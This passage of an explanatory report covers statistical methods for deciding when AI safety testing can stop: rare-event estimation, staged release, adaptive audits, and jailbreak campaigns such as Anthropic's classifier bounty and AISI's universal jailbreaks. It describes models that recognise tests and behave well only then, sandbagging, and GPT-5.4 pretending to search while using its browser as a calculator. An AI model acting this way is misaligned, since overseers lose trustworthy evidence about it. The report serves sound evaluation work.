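Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with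 72% for the simpler method, which matters because low forecasts lead to false clearance.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without sampling any answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any request's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

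In place of the missing trials, this method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses requires extrapolating by six.

A failure with a separate cause would break the second assumption. Suppose a phrase found in one request per 100,000 always makes the model give harmful answers. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, so the line through them would not account for the phrase, even though about 10,000 of every billion requests would contain it. Simulating deployment on real conversations makes the test requests more realistic, but a sample of the same size would miss the phrase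 just as often. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for such phrases.

Rewording a request can greatly change a model's chance of answering it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite. A test set with only one wording of each request could therefore badly misjudge the chance of rare failures.

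### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling makes the rare failure common and then corrects for having done so. Testers build an altered model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from it and count each harmful one according to how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

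Here N is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original model and the proposal.

If the true harm rate is one in a million, testers would need about 100 million ordinary trials to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of the rate. If they instead sample from a proposal distribution that makes every harmful answer 100,000 times as likely, 10% of the sampled answers are harmful. A sample of 1,000 then contains about 100 harmful answers, each counted as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimated harm rate is 100/100,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million, and its standard error is also about 10%.

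This works only if the proposal covers every important way of failing. Suppose the original model also has a second kind of failure, with a rate of nine in a million, that the proposal doesn't make any more likely. The true harm rate is now ten in a million. The estimate is still right on average over many repeated samples, but any single estimate will be far off. In 99.1% of samples of 1,000, no failure of the second kind appears, and testers get an estimate of about one in a million with a misleadingly small margin of error. In the other 0.9%, the second kind of failure usually appears once and counts in full, which makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

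Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. In their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. They could not check much lower estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, because their comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators may not have.

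Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the proposal, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They tested the method on two small models, using events whose true probability they could calculate, such as a chosen word appearing in a short continuation. For 60 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 128 samples were typically enough to get within a factor of 15 of the true value 95% of the time. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. The method reduced the number of samples needed by much less when the event required three words to appear in any order.

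An earlier approach, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), searches for rare answers by changing parts of existing ones step by step. When Yang and colleagues gave it a somewhat larger computing budget than their own method had, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

A developer that trusted the accuracy that Yang and colleagues report could clear a model if its estimated failure rate were no more than one-fifteenth of the unsafe rate. But they measured that accuracy on events whose probabilities were already known, and nobody knows the true probability that an agent will delete a production database. They warn that the weights in a sample "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", which are the paths that would make a clearance decision wrong.

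### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting keeps the original model but concentrates trials on cases close to failure. Testers score each case by how close it comes, keep the worst tenth and generate new cases like those, then repeat the process with the new cases. If it takes six stages to reach the failure, its probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The rule of thumb used in *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that six stages of 20,000 cases would be enough, for a total of 120,000 trials instead of 100 million.

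The method assumes that failures develop gradually and that the score can detect their early stages. It can miss a sudden failure, such as an immediate harmful answer to a trigger phrase, because no partial failure comes before it.

Liu and colleagues tested splitting on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They paused the model at intervals, grouped the unfinished stories, copied stories in small groups and dropped some from large ones. They weighted each story so that the final estimate was correct on average, however they formed the groups. With random groups, 91% of runs still returned an estimate of zero. Grouping by a toxicity score throughout was also less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because an unfinished story often shows no sign yet of turning toxic. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activations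 at first and switched to the toxicity score later. It roughly halved the number of samples needed, a much smaller reduction than in the textbook example.

Splitting did have one clear advantage when Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity after sampling. Three of the four splitting estimates stayed within about 2% of the true rate, while an importance-sampling estimate using Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on the original kind of story.

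Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their weights, to estimate how often the models produced extremely long answers. They used as few as 200 evaluations. Length suits the method because a long answer is an obvious step towards a longer one. However, the prompts were strings of words that a program built from random numbers. The researchers say the resulting probabilities are reference values for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

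The direction of an estimate's error also matters, because overestimating the chance of failure is safer than underestimating it when deciding whether to clear a model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that their splitting method was often more accurate than an older one when errors in both directions counted equally. The older method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted more. They also report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest events and returns zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety.

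*SCARCE* provides a guarantee that stays valid if testers stop early, based on Ville's inequality, like the e-processes described earlier. This guarantee limits the chance that the estimate is far too high, which protects a developer from having a model held back by mistake. To clear a model, testers need a limit on the chance that the estimate is far too low.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also collect the missing trials from real use. In a staged release, the developer gives a limited group access to the model, monitors the results, and widens access only if they meet a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners could have served as the first stage of such a release.

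The rules for interim looks carry over directly. For an unsafe rate of one in a million, a developer could use this one:

- Widen access after 3.7 million monitored uses without a harmful outcome.
- If there is one harmful outcome, wait until 5 million uses in all, and widen access only if there has been no other.
- Withdraw the model at the second harmful outcome, or at the first that meets a separate definition of severe harm.

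A model at the unsafe rate would pass at most about 5% of the time if uses are independent, monitoring catches every failure and the model doesn't change. If monitoring catches only half the failures, the developer needs twice as many uses. Setting the withdrawal rule in advance matters more here than in the laboratory, because customers will already depend on the model and withdrawing it will be expensive.

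The size of each stage determines how much harm can occur before the developer finds out. After n uses without a failure, the harm rate is probably below 3/n, so another n uses should cause no more than about three failures on average. A stage ten times as large could cause 30. A developer who doubled the total at each stage would get from 3.7 million uses to a billion in about eight stages. A popular service could reach those numbers within days, so the developer would spend most of the time between stages waiting for harm to come to light. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model won't report it, and the consequences may take months to appear.

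Early users may also differ from later ones. Trusted partners are unlikely to ask for poison recipes, so their millions of harmless uses are weak evidence about people who will. Jones and colleagues note that a small beta test can make test requests more like real ones but can't show how use will change over time. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live requests to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. A developer could then halt a stage when near misses become more common, before a failure occurs.

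### Failures that a developer can't afford to observe

Staged release still relies on seeing failures while they are few and limited in their effects, so it doesn't work when the first failure would be catastrophic. On the even-odds calculation, every doubling of use carries up to about a 50% chance of at least one failure. That may be tolerable for rude answers, but not for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Withdrawing the model afterwards would prevent a second failure, but it wouldn't undo the first or take back instructions that someone had already copied.

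Staged release also doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it, so the developer can neither limit the release nor withdraw it. The developer could offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later. That would provide evidence about the hosted version with its safeguards in place, but not about the altered versions that others could make from the weights.

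When a failure is too rare to appear in testing, the developer has to limit the harm it can do, for example by withholding dangerous tools or requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. If a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions, the model can fail a thousand times as often for the same amount of harm, and testing may be able to detect failures at that higher rate. The developer then also has to test the safeguard, including whether it tends to fail on the same cases as the model.

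## Can testing end when attackers adapt?

Testers can set a rule for when to end a campaign of attacks, but they can't base it on a count of harmless answers. The earlier calculations assume that requests are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses each request and uses refusals to adjust the next one, so the trials aren't independent. The attacker also needs only one request that works, however rare, and can then reuse or share it.

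Suppose one request in a million gets a usable answer in the poison test. Someone drawing requests at random would need about 700,000 for an even chance of finding one that works. If each reply showed which half of the remaining possibilities to search, 20 requests would be enough. Real replies reveal much less, but a low harm rate on random requests is still a poor guide to how many requests an attacker who learns from the replies would need.

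### Betting on where a model will fail

Testers can choose their cases adaptively too. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, an auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs, such as questions on one subject, for which the model's average score is below a set threshold. The auditor tests two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that no such subgroup exists. Rejecting it means that the model is not robust.
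- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's search will have settled on failing subgroups by the time it has used a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit.

In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and scores the model's answer. The auditor starts with two $1 bankrolls, betting one on wrong answers and, from case m onwards, the other on right answers. Both bankrolls are e-processes, so the auditor can stop when either reaches $20 and keep the probability of each kind of error at or below 5%. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor doesn't have to split the 5% between them.

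Suppose the threshold is 80% correct and the auditor bets as if the chosen subgroup scored only 60%. Each wrong answer doubles the fortune bet on wrong answers, and each right answer cuts it by a quarter. Five wrong answers in a row end the audit. If the subgroup does score 60%, the audit takes about 30 cases on average.

Passing takes longer, because the auditor might still find a failure within the budget. The researchers prove that, for this reason, no valid test can pass a deserving model before case m more often than the test's permitted error rate. With an unsafe rate of 1% and the 90% stake from earlier, the model needs 332 harmless answers in a row from case m onwards. If m is 500, the model can pass at case 831 at the earliest.

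Even then, passing shows only that the auditor wasn't drawing every case from failing subgroups, perhaps because it was bad at finding them. A second theorem gives a stronger guarantee for auditors that would eventually concentrate on a failing subgroup if one existed. As the budget grows, a pass from such an auditor comes to certify that there are no failing subgroups. Some automated search methods do this in the long run, and the researchers suggest combining them with experts, who can find failures sooner. They warn against claiming general robustness when the auditor is weak.

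Their experiments show why. One simulated a chemistry weakness in a system answering advanced science questions. An auditor that knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to demonstrate it. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system. Among auditors that didn't know where to look, the most successful retrained a predictor of the system's weak spots after every scored case. But these adaptive auditors took substantially longer to pass a system with no weakness.

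The other main experiment used a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the audit's threshold of 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories, which a test of average agreement would have missed.

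The audit can therefore stop after about 20 cases when it shows a large weakness, but that figure doesn't apply to clearing a dangerous model. The experiments also counted a subgroup only if it made up at least 5% of inputs. A request that gets round a model's safeguards may make up less than a billionth of ordinary use, but an attacker can send it repeatedly. Testers could lower the 5% limit, but finding smaller subgroups takes a larger budget.

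### What a failed attack campaign is worth

Kaur measures the whole campaign instead of the requests in it. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A campaign that fails then provides this many bits of evidence for safety:

log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that a model is acceptable. The campaign described earlier, which breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, provides 3.17 bits when it fails to break a model. A campaign that breaks unsafe and acceptable models at the same rate provides none.

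Evidence from independent campaigns adds up. Two failed campaigns of the 90%-and-10% kind favour safety by 81 to 1 and three by 729 to 1, so the regulator who wanted 100 to 1 would need three. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failures provide only 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the better campaign. An independent campaign must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from earlier campaigns. Two teams trained on the same published attacks would formally meet that condition but could easily miss the same weaknesses.

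Measuring the two rates precisely takes many campaigns. Suppose testers run ten campaigns against a model known to be unsafe and all ten succeed. They can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is at least 74%. If one of ten campaigns against an acceptable model succeeds, that rate could be as high as 39%. Even after these 20 campaigns, if both rates are at their cautious limits, a failed campaign is only 2.3 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one.

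It may also be hard to find a model that expert attackers can't break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system it tested. If a team given enough time breaks every system, its success no longer distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, but the time it took might.

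### Measuring how long attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the other's. The time also varied by company and kind of request, so a long time for biology doesn't show that the same model's safeguards against hacking are strong.

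A developer could require successful attacks to take at least a stated number of hours. But many attackers stop before they succeed. Averaging only the successful times makes a model look easier to break than it is, while counting everyone who stopped as a failure makes it look harder. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles this problem by including each person's data for the time they were observed.

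Suppose ten people attack a model. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 40 hours. Two give up at 15 hours, three at 30 and two at 50. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate survival, updates its estimate at each success:

| Hours | People still trying | Calculation | Estimated chance of no success yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 20 | 7 | 90% × 6/7 | 77% |
| 40 | 3 | 77% × 2/3 | 51% |

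The estimated chance of success within 40 hours is 49%, although only three in ten people succeeded. The estimate assumes that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If they left because they were stuck, the true chance is lower.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Helpful to a Fault*, with an automated attacker that tried up to ten plans against each of 176 harmful prompts. They counted plans instead of hours and treated a prompt still unbroken after ten plans as an unfinished attempt. To summarise the curve, they added up the share of prompts broken so far after each of the ten plans. If the first plan breaks 60% of prompts and later plans break no more, the total is 6. If those 60% are broken only by the tenth plan, the total is 0.6, although the ordinary success rate is 60% in both cases. The total covers only the plans tried, so it doesn't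 require extrapolating beyond the tenth.

If testers go H hours without a success, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident that successes come no more often than once every H/3 hours on average, provided the rate is constant. Trajectory Labs' roughly 74 hours without a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would support an average of at least about 25 hours between such jailbreaks.

### A long clean record, and what followed

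Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a much longer campaign. Anthropic had built classifiers that screened the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for weapons-related content. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

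*Constitutional Classifiers*, the accompanying paper (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimated the number of hours from usage logs and participants' own reports. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. With the round figure of 3,000 hours, the rule of three supports an average of at least 1,000 hours per universal jailbreak.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used what Anthropic considered a borderline case. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it.

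One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with an average of at least 1,000 hours per jailbreak, but not with concluding from the first campaign that none existed. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and questions had changed. The public test also made attacks easier, because participants got feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

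A rule that ended the test after five quiet days would have produced a clean result just before the first success. If successes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all four coming in the last two. Participants probably got better with practice, and they had to work through the questions one by one. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day. The rule of three assumes a constant success rate, which looks doubtful here, and attackers may be more likely to succeed in the later hours of a campaign than in the early ones.

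The definition of success affects the result as much as the number of hours does. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. In the first campaign, the best participants extracted harmful information, including fully detailed answers to as many as six of the ten questions. One report initially looked like a complete success, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it against the classifiers, though the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

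### From hours of effort to expected harm

Whether a thousand hours is enough depends on who wants to misuse the model and how long they are prepared to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

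Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours that member has spent. A separate team measures how much time account bans would add. The developer uses these curves to estimate E(r), the time it takes to get around the safeguards for r requests.

Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day. With an unguarded model, getting r answers takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r), so the novice reaches the same chance of success later, if at all. The yearly risk is:

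a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer does this calculation with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt an attack, and that 80 give up after 10 weeks and 20 after 30 weeks. With an unguarded model, the first group has a 1% chance of success and the second has 5%, which gives 1.8 successes a year. If safeguards make everything take three times as long, a 30-week attempt gets only as far as a 10-week attempt did before, so its chance of success falls to 1%. If the chance for a 10-week attempt falls to 0.1%, the total is 0.28 successes a year. Without any model the total might be 0.1,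 so the guarded model adds 0.18. The developer multiplies that by the damage from each success and compares the result with the threshold it has set.

The resulting stopping rule lets the developer end pre-release testing when a cautious estimate of the added risk is below the threshold. But Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue after release, searching the internet and black markets for attacks as real users would. If the estimate is rising towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so responding within a month is soon enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help, and the paper leaves that problem open.

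Continued testing is essential because the effort needed to find an attack is a poor guide to risk once someone shares it. Finding a jailbreak may take the first person 1,000 hours, but copying it takes almost no time. In the invented example, a published jailbreak would push the total back up towards 1.8 successes a year. Automation can have a similar effect. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours measured with human attackers may therefore go out of date quickly.

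The estimate also depends on many expert guesses. Nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist. The model assumes that attempts are independent and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions. It covers only novices, so it can't justify ending tests against a well-funded group. Its main advantage is that critics can see which guesses they disagree with.

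### Can developers repair every attack?

If testers keep finding attacks and the developer keeps repairing them, the attacks might eventually run out. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when that would happen. They start with a fixed list of N possible attacks and make three assumptions:

- In every round, each unrepaired attack has at least a chance ε of discovery, whatever has happened before.
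- The developer repairs every attack that testers find before the next round.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

An attack then remains unrepaired after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all N attacks gives the chance that any remain:

P(some attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

Running ln(N/δ)/ε rounds keeps that chance at or below δ. For 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence. The rounds needn't be independent, so testers can change their methods as they learn, as long as every remaining attack still has at least a 1% chance of discovery in each round.

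The number of attacks has little effect on the number of rounds required. A million attacks would need 1,682 rounds. Cutting the chance of discovery to 0.1% has a much larger effect, raising the requirement for 1,000 attacks to 9,904 rounds.

Testing can end much sooner if each repair also stops attacks similar to the one testers found. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and testers try one attack at random each round. If each repair stops only the attack they found, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to stop all 1,000. If each repair stops the whole family, they need about 29.

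Their conclusion changes if the list keeps growing, for example because new models accept longer inputs or use more tools. Each attack still gets repaired eventually, but others may remain at any given time. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. Any particular attack then has a 95% chance of being repaired within 299 rounds, but in the long run about 100 attacks are open at any time, no matter how many more rounds testers run.

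All three assumptions are hard to meet. Testers can't measure the chance of finding an attack that nobody has thought of, and if that chance is zero, the theorem doesn't apply. Majumdar and Chavan note that using a wide variety of test attacks doesn't prove the chance is above zero. They show that the theorem can still hold if the chance declines over time, as long as it declines slowly enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, testers will eventually find the attack. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they have a 50% chance of never finding it.

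Repairs may also fail. If only half of them work and the failed ones do no damage, the 991 rounds become 1,981. Checking a repair also takes repeated trials, because a language model may refuse an attack once and comply the next time. Showing that each of 1,000 repaired attacks now works less than 1% of the time would take 299 clean trials per attack, or 299,000 in all. The developer would have to repeat these after each update to check that the repairs still worked. Majumdar and Chavan built a prototype that checks whether an updated filter still blocks every attack on a growing list while letting through a list of harmless prompts. The check doesn't cover attacks that aren't on the list.

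Evaluators can't always check whether a developer's fixes work. The British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Since some attacks may always remain, Majumdar and Chavan also ask when it would stop being worthwhile to look for them. In their model, the attacker and the defender race to find a weakness. If the attacker wins, the weakness pays off until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up if:

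(defender's discovery rate) × (repair rate) ≥ v × r / c

where v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, r is how productive the search is, and c is the cost of searching. In their illustrative example the right-hand side is 4. With both of the defender's rates at 1, the attacker searches and wins half the time. Doubling both rates stops the attacks.

A developer could in principle invest in testing until it reached that point, but in the model, deterrence can cost more than the losses it prevents. The model's numbers aren't based on real attacks. Its losses are proportional to how long a weakness stays open, which fits a hijacked computer system better than weapon instructions that need to leak only once to cause harm.

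### Does a falling discovery rate mean that few failures remain?

A drop in newly discovered failures may mean that testers have run out of ideas. Suppose a model has 40 easy failures, each with a 20% chance of being found in a given round. Testers find about eight in the first round but only about one in the tenth. By the end of the twentieth, they have probably found all 40.

If there are also 1,000 harder failures, each with a 0.01% chance of discovery per round, testers still find about eight failures in the first round and hardly any by the twentieth, but nearly all of the harder ones remain undiscovered. The chance of finding nothing in ten further rounds is 66% if only the easy failures exist and 24% if the harder ones do too. Finding nothing in those rounds therefore favours the explanation that only the easy failures exist by less than 3 to 1.

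The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. If 500 separate sessions reveal 12 kinds of failure, three of them once each, that chance is about 3/500, or 0.6%. This applies only if the next session is like the earlier ones. An attacker with a different approach isn't drawing from the same distribution, so the estimate can approach zero while many failures remain.

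Using two teams gives a better check. Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with ten in common. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's failures, which suggests that it found about two-thirds of all failures. The total would then be about 30, of which the teams have found 25. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the teams search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. If both teams know the same tricks, or some failures are much easier to find than others, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

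Before treating a quiet period as a reason to stop, testers should bring in people with different methods. If the newcomers quickly find something, the earlier team had run out of ideas. If they find nothing, that is a better reason to stop than more quiet weeks from the original team, especially if the newcomers can find weaknesses that the developer has planted in a test copy.

Recent campaigns haven't always reached a quiet period. According to OpenAI's account of testing GPT-5.6, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent, the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched the specific jailbreaks reported to it and released the model, although the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

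## What if the model behaves differently in tests than in use?

More trials reduce random error, the luck involved in which results a limited sample happens to contain. They don't reduce bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 1% in use, exactly the unsafe rate in the poison test, but recognises 90% of test requests and always answers those harmlessly. Testers then see harm only among the other 10%:

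harm rate in the test = (1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%

If a model does harm 0.1% of the time in tests but 1% of the time in use, its test rate equals the safe rate. It therefore passes as often as a safe model would, 74% of the time on the 299-trial plan and 97% on the 628-trial plan. A longer test makes false clearance more likely here because it measures the wrong rate more precisely. After a million trials, testers would put the rate between about 0.094% and 0.106%, and the model would still do harm ten times as often in use.

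If testers knew the 90% figure, they could correct for it by requiring evidence that the rate in the test was below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials instead of 299. But they rarely know it, and a model that recognised every test would pass any number of trials.

A model might also adopt one policy for the whole campaign once it infers that it is under test. Kaur points out that this limits the evidence from all the trials together. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of noticing the poison test and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 50% chance of a clean run, however long the run is. A model that never did harm would always have a clean run, so a clean run can favour safety by at most 2 to 1. The 300 harmless answers that earlier favoured the safe rate by 15 to 1 now favour it by only 1.4 to 1.

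Test requests that differ from real ones also cause bias, as does too little effort to bring out an ability.

### Test prompts that don't resemble use

Anthropic found a gap of this kind when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The company's standard audit uses text conversations. In a small pilot, an automated auditor gave the model a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs and got it to write detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Some kinds of misuse in the pilot were absent or much rarer in text conversations, so testing with more text conversations would mostly have missed them.

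OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to make test requests more realistic. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying details and the old model's last answer. The unreleased model writes a new answer, and graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. OpenAI uses the counts to predict how often the model will misbehave after release, then checks the prediction by repeating the count on real conversations. It studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

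OpenAI compared these forecasts with results from the deliberately difficult prompts it uses for system cards and launch decisions. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content, which the prompts did not elicit from any of the four models. In ChatGPT, the rate of such content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation did no better than the prompts on the 14 smaller changes, predicting 8 correctly while the prompts predicted 9.

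The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were off by much more. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. More simulated conversations wouldn't have fixed this, because the error came mainly from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. OpenAI had revised these forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the results.

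A developer can allow for an error of known size. If the real rate might be 21 times the simulated rate, the developer needs about 6,300 clean trials instead of 299 to support a rate below 1% in use. But 21 is the largest error OpenAI found for one model, and the next model's error could be larger.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that only the new model has. The evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a single case. OpenAI found that an automated search of the simulations would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to use it. That behaviour was fairly common, so the search might miss a rarer one.

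Coding agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitator had enough information, including the code as it stood at the time, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Replacing them with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

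### Abilities that take more effort to bring out

Suppose a hacking task takes a model 20 million tokens, and testers stop each attempt at one million. After 299 failures, they can claim a success rate below 1%, but only for attempts that short, and an attacker may pay for longer ones.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the token budget matters. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the models whether each answer was correct.

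| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
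| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The results on hacking challenges are more worrying for safety testing. McFadyen and colleagues had data on ten models' attempts at 71 challenges, with each attempt capped at 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap, so even that many tokens weren't enough to measure the most they could do.

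Newer models made better use of large budgets, so a test that keeps the same budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the one before. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't say how those abilities were elicited is only a claim about a test configuration.

### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers who report low scores on dangerous tasks usually imply that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* spells out how this argument applies to hacking. Testers first break the total risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers concentrate on the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model that can't manage those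 is very unlikely to manage harder ones.

Next, they choose hacking exercises to stand in for each scenario and justify the choice with expert advice or baseline experiments. They then test the model on these exercises and explain why the test is good enough. The explanation has to cover weak elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model).

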